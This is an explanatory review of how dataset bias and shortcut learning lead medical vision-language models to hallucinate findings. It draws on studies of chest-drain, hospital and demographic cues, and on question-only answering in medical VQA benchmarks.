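# Shortcut learning and dataset bias as sources of hallucination in medical multimodal models

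## How a biased medical dataset can produce a false statement

Medical multimodal models are AI systems that take a medical image and text as input and produce text. Researchers mostly build them for two tasks. In medical visual question answering (medical VQA), the model answers a written question about an image, for instance whether a chest X-ray shows fluid around the lungs. In report generation, it writes the text that a radiologist would otherwise dictate. The models write fluently, but some of their statements are false. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* (Mehmood, Khan and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 50 original studies and listed hallucinated findings first among four barriers to clinical use. The false statements are clinically plausible, and common measures of text quality may miss them.

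*Focus on What Matters* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about a brain MRI that contains a tumour. LLaVA-Med, an early medical chatbot that accepts images, answered "Alzheimer's disease". The paper's map of the model's attention, meaning the weight it gave to each patch of the image, lay largely over irrelevant background. Attention maps are weak evidence about causes, so the map doesn't establish why the model went wrong, but one possible source of the error is the training data. If a dataset makes some answers likely before anyone looks at the image, training on it rewards a model for giving those answers.

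### The parts of the model and the training rule

Most models that converse about images have three parts. An image encoder cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. A connector, sometimes a single linear layer, converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then takes the converted image and the typed question as one sequence and produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

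The language model receives only a compressed version of the image. In the 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma, Google's open medical model, an encoder with 400 million parameters reduces an image of 896 × 896 pixels, about 800,000 in total, to 256 vectors called image tokens (*MedGemma vs GPT-4*, 2025).

The language model has already been trained on an enormous amount of text before it is adapted to medicine. *Multimodal AI in Healthcare* (2026) summarises how LLaVA-Med's developers adapted theirs in two stages. They first trained only the connector, then trained both the connector and the language model on conversations generated by GPT-4. The encoder stayed frozen throughout, and the adaptation took less than 15 hours on one machine with eight graphics processors. MedGemma's developers did retrain their encoder, on more than 33 million medical image–text pairs according to the *MedGemma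 Technical Report* (2025), though all but 635,000 of those pairs were patches of pathology slides.

Both models learn to write by next-token prediction. At each position *t* the model gives a probability to every possible next token, based on the image, the prompt and the tokens so far. In the notation of Chang and colleagues, slightly simplified, the training loss is

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | image, prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

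where yₜ is the token that the radiologist or annotator actually wrote. The loss is low when that token had a high probability. Nothing in the formula depends on why it had a high probability. A model that found the fluid on the X-ray and a model that merely matched the usual answer to questions about fluid get the same credit for the same word.

### Hallucinations, biases and shortcuts

A hallucination is a fluent statement that the image, the supplied record or medical knowledge does not support. Work on everyday photographs often uses a narrower definition. *Residual Decoding* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026), for example, counts only mismatches with the picture. The wider definition is necessary in medicine because a model can describe a scan correctly and then draw a conclusion that no physician would accept. *MedHallTune* (Yan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses similarly broad categories,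 which include wrong attributes given to real tissue, distorted clinical knowledge, and objects that do not exist, such as an imaginary mass in the brain.

Reporting an absent finding is a fabrication, and failing to report a present one is an omission. Omissions need to be counted separately because a report can leave out a finding without containing a false sentence.

A dataset bias is a pattern in the collected data that is weaker or absent where people use the model. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right output in the training data but is not the evidence the task calls for. The term "shortcut learning" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which grouped several older ideas under it, including dataset bias and the "Clever Hans" effect. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that people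 still use the related terms loosely.

In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned position instead of shape. Both rules fit the training data, which gave no indication of which one the researchers intended. A practical way to tell them apart is to test the network on new data from the same source and on data without the regularity. A shortcut rule works only on the first, while the intended rule works on both.

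*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists hospital markers, image resolution and patient demographics among the cues that medical imaging models may use as shortcuts. Multimodal models can also use the wording of the question and the habits of report writers.

Physicians routinely and rightly use base rates, so not every expectation is a shortcut. Suppose that 80% of the patients who get a certain scan have a particular finding, which makes the odds 4 to 1 before anyone looks at the image. The scan looks clean, and a scan this clean is 20 times as common in patients without the finding as in patients with it. The odds drop to 4 to 20, or 1 to 5, and the probability falls to about 17%. This prior is legitimate because it is true of the patients at hand and the image can overturn it. The same 80% becomes a problem when it comes from a different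 set of patients, or when the image no longer changes the estimate.

*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) explains shortcuts in image classifiers by differences in disease prevalence. If a disease is common in one group of training images and rare in another, and a visible feature distinguishes the groups, the model becomes overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other. On this account, the model has tied its prior for the disease to the wrong feature, and a designer could correct the prior without changing the encoder. This explanation fits classifiers that output one probability better than it fits models that generate text, because a sentence such as "the X-ray shows consolidation" is a claim about the image. If a model writes that sentence because of prevalence, the statement has no visual grounding, meaning that it does not depend on the image evidence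 that would justify it, even if it happens to be true.

### What the loss rewards

The clean-scan calculation multiplies prior odds by evidence. In logarithms the multiplication becomes a sum, and the same split applies to anything a multimodal model outputs:

log P(answer | image, question) = log P(answer | question) + log [P(image | answer, question) / P(image | question)]

The term log P(answer | question) is the language prior, which measures how likely the answer is from the text alone. The log ratio is the image's contribution. It is positive when the image makes the answer more likely, negative when it makes the answer less likely, and zero when it makes no difference. The identity is Bayes' rule, and researchers have used versions of it for some years. *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (2023) contains an early treatment. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2026)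 call the image's contribution the visual information gain in *Decomposed On-Policy Distillation for Vision-Language Reasoning*.

The language prior is hard to measure directly because the model requires an image as input, so two methods approximate it. *VLIS* (2023) describes feeding the model an all-black and an all-white picture and treating the resulting probabilities as the text-only ones. Chen and colleagues express the prior as an average over many sampled images.

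The loss is the negative of the left-hand side, so a model can lower it by improving either term. When 80% of a set of yes/no questions have the answer "yes" and the wording gives no other clue, a model that starts by giving both answers equal probability has an average loss of 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2). If it learns only that "yes" is right 80% of the time, it cuts the loss by more than a quarter, to 0.500, without using the images. To reduce the loss further, it must extract information from the images, which is harder.

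A model that generates reports can make much of its training progress from the text alone, because most sentences in most reports describe normal anatomy in stock phrases. *Curriculum-Driven 3D CT Report Generation via Language-Free Visual Grafting and Zone-Constrained Compression* (Bumgardner, Klusty and colleagues, 2026) attributes about 90% of the training gradient (the signal used to update the model's parameters) to normal text in its chest CT reports. The paper describes the result as a collapse in which the language model attends mainly to the preceding text and largely disregards the image tokens. Before the researchers changed the training text, generation collapsed within one to four passes through the data.

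The best measurement of whether improving a model's language also improves its use of the image comes from outside medicine. Yoon and colleagues trained small models to imitate a larger one and split the training signal into a language part and a visual part. For the tokens that depended least on the image, the gradients of the two parts were about 60 degrees apart, so progress on one brought some progress on the other. For the tokens that depended most on the image, the angle was about 92 degrees, close to a right angle, where a small step that improves the language does nothing for the vision. If this carries over to medicine, a model could learn to sound like a radiologist without getting any better at seeing what a radiologist sees in the image.

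The angles may differ between training a model to imitate a larger one and training it on written reports. On the most image-dependent tokens, the ordinary combined gradient was about 42 degrees from the visual one, so ordinary training does push a model towards using the image, although much of each step goes in other directions.

Some information seems to get lost between the image encoder and the model's answer. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) compares MedGemma with MedSigLIP, the stand-alone release of its image encoder, on four datasets of skin conditions. MedSigLIP picked the class name most similar to the image, and it beat MedGemma on all four datasets, by an average of 10.26 percentage points. On Fitzpatrick17k, MedSigLIP scored 28.37% and MedGemma scored 16.73%. Part of the gap may come from the format, because picking the nearest label is easier than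 generating an answer. Still, the encoder had extracted information that MedGemma's answers did not reflect.

In the extreme case, the image tokens carry no information about the answer once the question is known, so P(answer | image, question) equals P(answer | question) for every answer. *Evidence-Grounded Trustworthy Multimodal Reasoning and Evaluation Benchmark in Complex Urban Scenes* (2026) derives this limit for street scenes, but it holds for any subject.

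Suppose a dataset has 1,000 questions of the form "Is this finding present?", and the correct answer is "yes" for 800 and "no" for 200. A model that ignores the image and always gives the more common answer reaches 80% accuracy, which looks respectable in a results table. All its errors are fabrications, because it reports the finding in all 200 patients who do not have it. If the proportions were reversed, it would make 200 omissions and no fabrications.

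The bias in the output also depends on how the model chooses its answers. A model that always picks the likelier answer says "yes" every time, even though only 80% of the answers in the data are "yes". A model that drew its answers at random, 80% "yes" and 20% "no", would match the proportions in the dataset but would be right only 68% of the time. Over 1,000 questions, it would produce 160 fabrications and 160 omissions.

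### When a shortcut becomes a hallucination

A model can rely on a shortcut for years and be right nearly every time. For the shortcut to produce a false statement, three conditions have to hold together:

1. The cue predicted the answer in the training data.
2. The cue was easier to learn than the evidence.
3. In the case at hand, the cue and the truth part ways.

*Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis* (2022) gives an example of how dataset bias and shortcut learning combine. Scanners from two manufacturers produce visibly different images, say in average brightness, and all the patients with the disease were scanned on machine A and all the healthy ones on machine B. Brightness then predicts the disease and is much easier to detect than the signs of the disease itself, so a model can score perfectly on the training set by learning to recognise the manufacturer.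 If a healthy patient is later scanned on machine A, a classifier outputs the wrong label. A multimodal model trained on the same scans would write a sentence describing disease that is not there, and for a sick patient scanned on machine B it would leave the disease out.

Why one cue is easier to learn than another is less clear than the example suggests. Geirhos and colleagues list the architecture, the training data, the loss and the optimisation method as influences. The last two are directly relevant to the models described here. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and next-token training applies this loss at every position. Gradient descent also tends towards simple functions. But researchers usually infer that a cue was easy from the fact that a model learned it, so it is circular to then explain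 the learning by how easy the cue was. The condition that a cue be easy is most useful when researchers can measure difficulty independently, for instance by training a separate model to predict only the cue.

Shortcuts go unnoticed when the test set comes from the same source as the training data, because the cue then gives the wrong answer only as often as it did in training. In the example of 1,000 questions, that is 20% of the time. In a clinic where only 20% of patients have the finding, the same always-"yes" model would fabricate it 800 times in 1,000.

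### The data: reports and the labels taken from them

Much of the research on chest X-rays relies on one dataset, MIMIC-CXR. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes 377,110 images from 227,835 imaging studies, each study with a free-text report. The images come from 65,379 patients treated at one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess, between 2011 and 2016 (*Ran Score*, 2026). A model trained on this dataset therefore learns from one hospital's patients and machines, and from one department's way of writing reports. CheXpert Plus, the other large public dataset of this kind, has 223,462 image–report pairs from 64,725 patients (*CCS*, 2026).

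A radiology report draws on more than the image. *Looking at Radiology Report Generation through a Causal Lens* (Kumar, Shejole and Bhattacharyya, 2026) describes a causal chain in which the image and the clinical context together shape the radiologist's interpretation, and the interpretation produces the report. Reports in MIMIC-CXR accordingly contain sections headed Indication, Comparison and History, whose content comes largely from outside the image. Context also affects the findings themselves. Radiologists rely on earlier reports of the same patient, a habit that accounts for about 6% of diagnostic errors in radiology, by one estimate the paper cites. The way a referring doctor frames the case can also skew what they see.

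When a model gets only the image, part of the report text it is trained to reproduce depends on facts it never receives. Statements about a patient's earlier scans are the clearest example. Training still rewards the model for giving those words a high probability, and its best available strategy is to guess them from how often they occur. Next-token training on such reports therefore teaches the model to fabricate to some extent, even if every report is accurate.

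Reports also leave things out, because radiologists concentrate on what matters for the patient and may not mention a harmless finding that is plainly visible. *Pretraining of Medical Visual Encoders Toward Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) raises a related concern that training the encoder on report generation may suppress local image detail that is not immediately needed to predict the report.

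The same gaps pass into the labels. Programs, rather than human readers, labelled most of these images from the report text. MIMIC-CXR used NegBio and the CheXpert labeller, which shares its name with the dataset it came with. *From Bench to Bedside* (2025) lists the 14 labels, which include pneumonia, pleural effusion, fracture, support devices and "No Finding". For each label, the program can return positive, negative or uncertain, or leave the field blank if the report does not mention the finding.

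A missing label does not mean that a finding is absent, but researchers often have to decide how to count it. Google's team evaluated MedGemma on MIMIC-CXR under two conventions. For one test set, they used labels that radiologists had checked and excluded missing and uncertain cases. For the other, they used the original labels and counted missing and uncertain cases as negative. Under the second convention, a small effusion that the radiologist saw but did not mention is labeled absent. If a model correctly detects it, the detection is scored as a false positive, just as a fabricated finding would be. Training on such labels also teaches the model that the finding is rarer than it is.

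### The data: question sets

Four datasets appear often in work on medical VQA. VQA-RAD and SLAKE consist mainly of questions about radiology images, and PathVQA covers pathology. All three mix closed questions, usually answered yes or no, with open questions answered in a word or phrase. PMC-VQA uses figures from biomedical articles and offers multiple-choice answers, so a model can answer with a single letter, as in the training set-up that *PMC-VQA* (2023) describes.

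The original VQA-RAD split has some of the same images in its training and test sets, so a model can score higher by memorizing them. Google's team used a different split for that reason, and also dropped PathVQA from MedGemma's training data over potential quality problems. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025) reports accuracies of 11.5% to 33% on VQA-RAD and SLAKE for models given no image, and *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) concludes that scores on datasets like these overstate visual reasoning.

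Benchmark scores can overstate a model's ability to interpret medical images, and it is hard to tell by how much from the scores alone. In the experiments of Chang and colleagues, LLaVA-Med answered 52.49% of PathVQA's closed questions correctly, which is close to chance. After fine-tuning, or further training to adapt it to a particular dataset, it answered 90.95% correctly. The model may have learned to interpret pathology slides, or it may have learned which questions in PathVQA usually have the answer "yes". Either would raise its score on test questions from the same source, so the score doesn't show which it learned.

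## Image marks and scanner traces used in place of disease

A model can take shortcuts from the image as well as from the wording of the question. Clinical images can show lettering, tubes, pacemakers, the contrast and noise of a particular scanner, and signs of the patient's age and sex. Any of these can correlate with a diagnosis in the training data.

### From a chest drain to a false sentence

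Pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. On an X-ray it may show only as a faint line near the edge of the lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is much easier to see than the disease.

Suppose a multimodal model trains on such images and their reports. Its encoder turns patches showing the drain into recognisable vectors, which the connector passes to the language model. In the training reports, the word "pneumothorax" follows these vectors more often than it follows others, so the next-token loss rewards the model for making the word more probable whenever a drain is visible. For a patient whose lung has re-expanded but whose drain is still in place, the model writes "There is a small pneumothorax", which is a fabrication. If a patient in the emergency department has a collapsed lung but no drain yet, the missing drain may lead the model to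 write "No pneumothorax", an omission stated as a denial.

When a model relies on a drain instead of the disease, the drain's effect on the answer counts as part of the image's contribution, not the language prior. Blanking the image would probably change the answer, and that change could look like visual grounding even though the model was using the wrong part of the image.

Most of the evidence for this chain comes from studies of classifiers, which output a probability for each disease and do not generate text. These studies show that networks learn such cues and use them. The classifier and encoder studies below do not show the last step, in which a cue in the features leads to a false sentence, so that step is an inference.

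### Hospital identity and pneumonia

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained convolutional neural networks (CNNs, then the standard image classifiers) on chest X-rays. Their 158,323 images came from three American hospital systems, with pneumonia rates of 34.2% at Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana University's network. They evaluated the networks by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value near 0 means the ranking is backwards.

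A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two combined, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone, 0.733 on the NIH's alone, and 0.815 on images from Indiana. It could do better on the mixture than on either part because, at the two hospitals' pneumonia rates, about three in four of the patient comparisons that determine the AUC matched a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia against an NIH patient without it. Knowing the hospital is enough to get those comparisons right. Ranking the X-rays by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861.

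A network trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark left and right helped, but the network could identify the source without them. In a sample of 100 NIH images, each divided into 49 regions, an average of 35.7 regions per image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Another network separated portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department with no errors in 6,254 test images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia rates were 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

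Zech and colleagues directly tested whether a pneumonia model would use a cue that it could detect. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of each group overall. The groups differed only in how the cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
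| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it tended to do on X-rays from elsewhere. The Indiana figures are imprecise, since only 39 of the X-rays there had pneumonia, but the pattern holds whichever hospital had the higher rate. The natural difference in rates may also be partly due to labelling. Mount Sinai's labels counted pneumonia as present when the radiologist had only raised it as a possibility, so a network that recognised the hospital was also detecting which labelling rule applied.

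### Chest drains and pneumothorax

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a CNN trained on ChestX-ray14, the NIH's public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set and found a drain in 80% of them. The network's AUC was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall AUC of 0.87 concealed this difference and mostly reflected performance on patients who had already been treated, even though an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

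A hypothetical calculation shows how much a model could rely on chest drains. Suppose drains appear on 80% of X-rays with a pneumothorax and 5% of those without. A model that has learned these rates multiplies its odds of pneumothorax by 16 when it sees a drain (0.80 / 0.05) and divides them by almost 5 when it doesn't (0.95 / 0.20). In an emergency department, hardly anyone has a drain yet, with or without a pneumothorax, so its absence should barely change the odds.

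Doctors may put drains into the larger and more obvious pneumothoraces, so the gap between 0.94 and 0.77 doesn't prove that the network used the drain. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) later examined a known difference in how well classifiers detect pneumothorax in men and in women, whose X-rays show drains at different rates. With the natural mix of drains in the CheXpert data, the difference was significant (p < 0.001). After the researchers balanced the data by drain, it was no longer significant (p > 0.1), and they attributed a large part of that difference to the shortcut. A non-significant result doesn't prove equality, but the size and visibility of the disease can't easily explain why balancing the drains mattered.

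Hospitals everywhere treat pneumothorax with drains, so a test at a second hospital might not expose this shortcut. Zech and colleagues had already warned that models that rely on common medical practice may generalise well but have little clinical use.

### COVID-19 and the position of a letter

Many early COVID-19 datasets combined a source that held only COVID-19 cases with comparison images from other sources. In a 2021 article by the Allen School, the University of Washington's computer science school, the researcher Joseph Janizek called this worst-case confounding, in which a system can "recognize datasets instead of learning any true disease pathology".

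DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, investigated which cues COVID-19 detectors used. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they built a model representative of those in dozens of publications, varied it slightly, and audited hundreds of versions on thousands of X-rays. The models performed worse on new datasets.

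The strongest part of *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* is a set of image edits. The researchers swapped the left/right markers between a COVID-19 image and a negative one. Adding a marker common in COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of the disease, and the opposite swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, although the patient's lungs were unchanged.

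Cropping out the lettering wouldn't remove every such cue. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) showed that contrast and sharpness, which depend on the machine and its settings, can also serve as shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays. DeGrave and colleagues pointed out that good results at a new hospital don't rule out shortcuts, because the same cue may work there too.

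### X-rays with the lungs removed

A researcher who doesn't know which cue to look for can remove the legitimate evidence and measure how well the model still performs. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, did this with 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish dataset. They trained separate CNNs on whole images, images with the lungs blacked out, and images showing only the lungs. In one version, they covered the lungs with a rectangle, because a mask that follows their outline still reveals their shape.

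A network trained and tested on images with the whole rectangle removed still reached an AUC of 0.74 for pneumonia and at least 0.85 for pleural effusion. The researchers showed a radiology resident 35 cases of disease with the lungs hidden, and he found two. One was an enlarged heart, which was still visible because the researchers had masked only the lungs. The networks used information that a trained reader doesn't recognise as disease.

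More strangely, the network trained on whole images scored 0.86 for effusion with the lungs hidden and 0.47 with only the lungs visible. Its score recovered to 0.91 when the researchers showed the full rectangle around the lungs, so it was partly using the area at their borders. Some of that may be legitimate evidence, because an effusion is fluid around the lung. The 0.47 therefore somewhat overstates the problem, but the 0.86 with the lungs hidden is harder to explain this way.

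On ChestX-ray14, the scores of the networks trained on images without lungs fell to between 0.51 and 0.63, as expected if their cues were specific to PadChest. Scores for the networks trained on whole images also fell, to between 0.56 and 0.72, so the drop alone isn't a sign of shortcuts. An attribution method, which estimates how much each region contributed to the output, showed that one network used pacemakers as well as the heart to classify hearts as enlarged. It also highlighted areas at the edge of the image for no apparent reason. Sourget and colleagues tested one CNN design and noted that nobody had yet studied how robust vision–language models were to shortcuts in images other than everyday photographs.

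### Shortcuts in contrastive pretraining

Many multimodal models take their encoder from contrastive pretraining, the method behind OpenAI's CLIP. An image encoder and a text encoder each produce one vector per input. Training takes a batch of N image–text pairs, computes the similarity sᵢⱼ between image i and text j, and rewards a high similarity for the true pairs. In its simplest form, for matching images to texts, the loss is

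L = − (1/N) Σᵢ log [exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ)]

The contrastive loss is low when each image is closer to its own text than to the other texts in the batch. Any feature shared by an image and its text can lower the loss if the other pairs lack it. If every X-ray carried a serial number and every report repeated it, the encoders could reach a very low loss by matching these numbers, and the gradient would then do little to make them learn anything about lungs.

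Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues ran almost exactly this experiment on everyday photographs in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*. They added matching, meaningless identifiers to images and their captions. Both a small model trained from scratch and a fine-tuned CLIP then learned mainly the identifiers and suppressed other information in the captions. Two existing methods for reducing shortcuts helped only partly.

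Medical reports contain no such serial numbers, but they do mention tubes, catheters and pacemakers, so contrastive training rewards an encoder for representing a device such as a drain. This is harmless in itself, since the drain is in the image and a report should mention it, but it becomes harmful when training also links the drain to the disease.

In *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, Palepu and Beam (2022) expected that a model trained to match images with detailed reports would ignore a mark that the reports never mention. They gave each of five findings its own symbol and printed symbols on each MIMIC-CXR training image with a probability of 0.9. The symbols on a marked image matched the patient's true findings with a probability of 0.9. Otherwise, the image got the symbols for all the findings the patient did not have. Overall, 81%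 of the images had correct marks, 9% had wrong ones and 10% had none.

Palepu and Beam trained an ordinary CNN on the labels and a CLIP-style model on the reports. They then trained both further on a small set of unmarked images (2,235 X-rays, according to their slides). They tested the models on 234 CheXpert X-rays labelled by radiologists, in three versions: without marks, with the finding's symbol on every positive image, and with that symbol on every negative image. The table gives average AUCs for the models trained on marked images.

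| Model | No marks | Marks on positives | Marks on negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| CLIP-style | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |
| CNN after clean training | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| CLIP-style after clean training | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

The CNN followed the marks almost perfectly, even after the clean training. An ordinary test would have missed this because the CNN did well on clean images. The CLIP-style model recovered much better, and the paper's title refers to this comparison. Before the clean training, however, misleading marks mostly reversed its ranking too. The reports never mentioned the symbols, but they described the findings that the symbols tracked, and this indirect link was apparently enough for the model to learn the shortcut.

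The result from before clean training seems more relevant to a model with a frozen encoder, such as LLaVA-Med. If a shortcut is already in the encoder, later training can only adjust the connector and language model to ignore it. This is conjecture, because Palepu and Beam generated no text. They also acknowledged that their marks were probably more predictive than the cues in a typical dataset.

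### Age, sex and race

Some cues come from the patients themselves and cannot be cropped out. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, studied CheXzero, a contrastive model trained on MIMIC-CXR images and reports. They fitted a linear classifier to its frozen features and tested how well it could identify a patient's group in 480 X-rays balanced for sex, age and race. The AUC was 0.92 for female patients, 0.94 for ages 18 to 40, and 0.78 for Black patients. Three radiologists, each with more than ten years of experience, did fairly well on sex, much worse on age, and only marginally better than guessing on race.

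Yang and colleagues measured underdiagnosis, or how often the model classed an ill patient as healthy. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate was higher for women, patients aged 18 to 40 and Black patients, and higher still for Black women. The rates for women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 differed by around 20 percentage points. On PadChest, the researchers examined 48 findings that the model detected reasonably well. The gap between the sexes exceeded 5 points for 31 of them, and the gap between the youngest adults and the oldest patients exceeded 20 points for 45. Radiologists showed smaller gaps on the CheXpert test set, although the model's overall accuracy matched or beat theirs on the three findings highlighted in the study.

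These results are consistent with the model using demographic cues, but they don't establish that it does. Groups with more underdiagnosis had less overdiagnosis, as would happen if the model had learned that young patients are usually healthy and shifted all their scores towards "no finding". Disease rates differed significantly between the groups in MIMIC-CXR, so such a shift could be justified, at least where the same rates hold. It would still cause the model to miss disease in young patients who have it.

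Differences in the mix of cases can also create a gap between demographic groups, even when the model treats everyone alike. For example, a group with more cases of a subtle disease will have more misses. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a fairer comparison, in which every group has the same combination of findings and of positive and negative cases. Yang and colleagues didn't match groups this way in their main comparisons of underdiagnosis.

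CheXzero also does not write reports. To test for pneumonia, the researchers checked whether the image was closer to "The patient has pneumonia" or to "The patient has no pneumonia". A report generator with the same bias would omit more findings in the underdiagnosed groups, but this is a prediction based on CheXzero's scores.

### Tools that search for shortcuts in embeddings

These audits take a lot of expert time, so researchers have tried to automate them by analysing embeddings, the vectors that an encoder produces for whole images. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the embeddings of the pneumothorax cases with a standard clustering algorithm. In the cluster with many errors, 17% of the cases had drains, against 84% in the cluster with few errors. With this method, an auditor would have been able to find the drains without anyone labelling them. The method did not separate the groups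 usefully on a dataset of bone and joint X-rays.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) explains why clustering might miss subtle differences in how machines acquire images. Training pushes a network to discard variation that doesn't help its task, so such variation may be faint in the embeddings even when it harms performance. Sorting patients by recorded attributes doesn't solve this, because clinical records often omit the relevant property of the signal.

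Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, combined more than 20 detection methods in one software package. The package looks for cases where

I(E; A | Y) > 0

Here E is the embedding, A is an attribute such as sex, and Y is the diagnosis. The expression means that the embedding still carries information about the attribute among patients with the same diagnosis. The researchers ran 13 of the methods on embeddings from several encoders, including MedSigLIP. On CheXpert, six to eight methods detected sex, and six or seven detected age and race.

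Those counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because three of the 13 methods gave a false alarm every time on artificial data with no shortcut. Of the other ten, three to five flagged sex on CheXpert and two or three did on MIMIC-CXR. The methods also gave identical patterns for age and race within every encoder, which Cajas and colleagues attribute to crude yes/no thresholds. Even a reliable detection would show only that the cue is available. A chest X-ray shows a patient's anatomy, so an embedding that captures it well will probably contain information about sex and age, whether or not a model relies on them.

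### Evidence from generated answers

*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* describes a test of models that do generate text: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers paired each of 286 diagnostic puzzles from a radiology series with eight combinations of race and sex, which gave 123,552 responses. Accuracy changed with the assigned identity in some conditions. It was significantly lower for one racial or ethnic group in ten instances, four of which concerned Black patients.

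Basic prompts produced ten significant demographic differences, a method that samples several answers and compares them produced four, and asking the models to reason step by step produced none. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the prompts. Because the differences disappeared with step-by-step prompting, they are unlikely to come only from the information the encoder captures.

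This is evidence that a demographic cue can change a written diagnosis. But the researchers assigned the race and sex themselves, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model infers them from the image and then writes something false. A direct test would change only the cue in the image, for example by erasing a drain from an X-ray, and compare the model's reports before and after. Occlusion tests, which hide part of the image from a report generator, come closer to this than any classifier study can.

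## Answers taken from the question instead of the image

In medical VQA, a model can take shortcuts from the text as well as from image features such as chest drains. Some findings are usually present when a question names them, a list of options narrows the choice, and some answers are more common than others across a whole dataset. A model that learns these regularities can often answer correctly from its language prior alone. It may still give a detailed description of what the image supposedly shows.

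### Clues in the wording and the options

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer et al., 2026) tested MedGemma-27B-text, a version of MedGemma that takes no images, on yes/no questions about chest X-rays. When asked whether a finding was present, the model answered "yes" 92.6% of the time. On 452 questions that covered only findings that were present, it scored 91.8%, which was 4.5 percentage points higher than Gemma-4-26B, a general-purpose multimodal model that did receive the X-rays. The high score came from the make-up of this question set, where answering "yes" every time would have scored 100%. On another 1,400 questions, where the right answer was "yes" for 650 and "no" for 750, its tendency to answer "yes" gave it a score of only 46.4%, lower than the 53.6% it would have got by answering "no" every time.

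Multiple-choice options can reveal more about the answer than a yes/no question does. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) selected 175 questions from a benchmark of *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) cases that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Some were little more than "What is the diagnosis?" GPT-5 scored 37.7% on these questions without the images, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among the five options.

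The researchers then replaced the wrong options, one at a time, with options from unrelated questions. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 33.1%, 29.2%, 24.3% and then 20.0%. The question and the right answer stayed the same, so GPT-5's advantage over guessing had depended on the original wrong options. With the image, the same replacements raised its accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%, because the image makes irrelevant options easy to rule out.

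GPT-5 may have memorised some of these cases, which are available online. Or the options may form a pattern that hints at the answer. For example, people who write exams tend to make the wrong options resemble the right one, so the option that has most in common with the others is a good guess. Replacing the options disrupts both memory and pattern-based guessing, so the test can't distinguish between them. Shuffling the original options lowered GPT-5's accuracy to 32.0%, a loss of ten questions out of 175, and left the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini unchanged. Memory for the position of the answer therefore probably explains only a small part of the effect.

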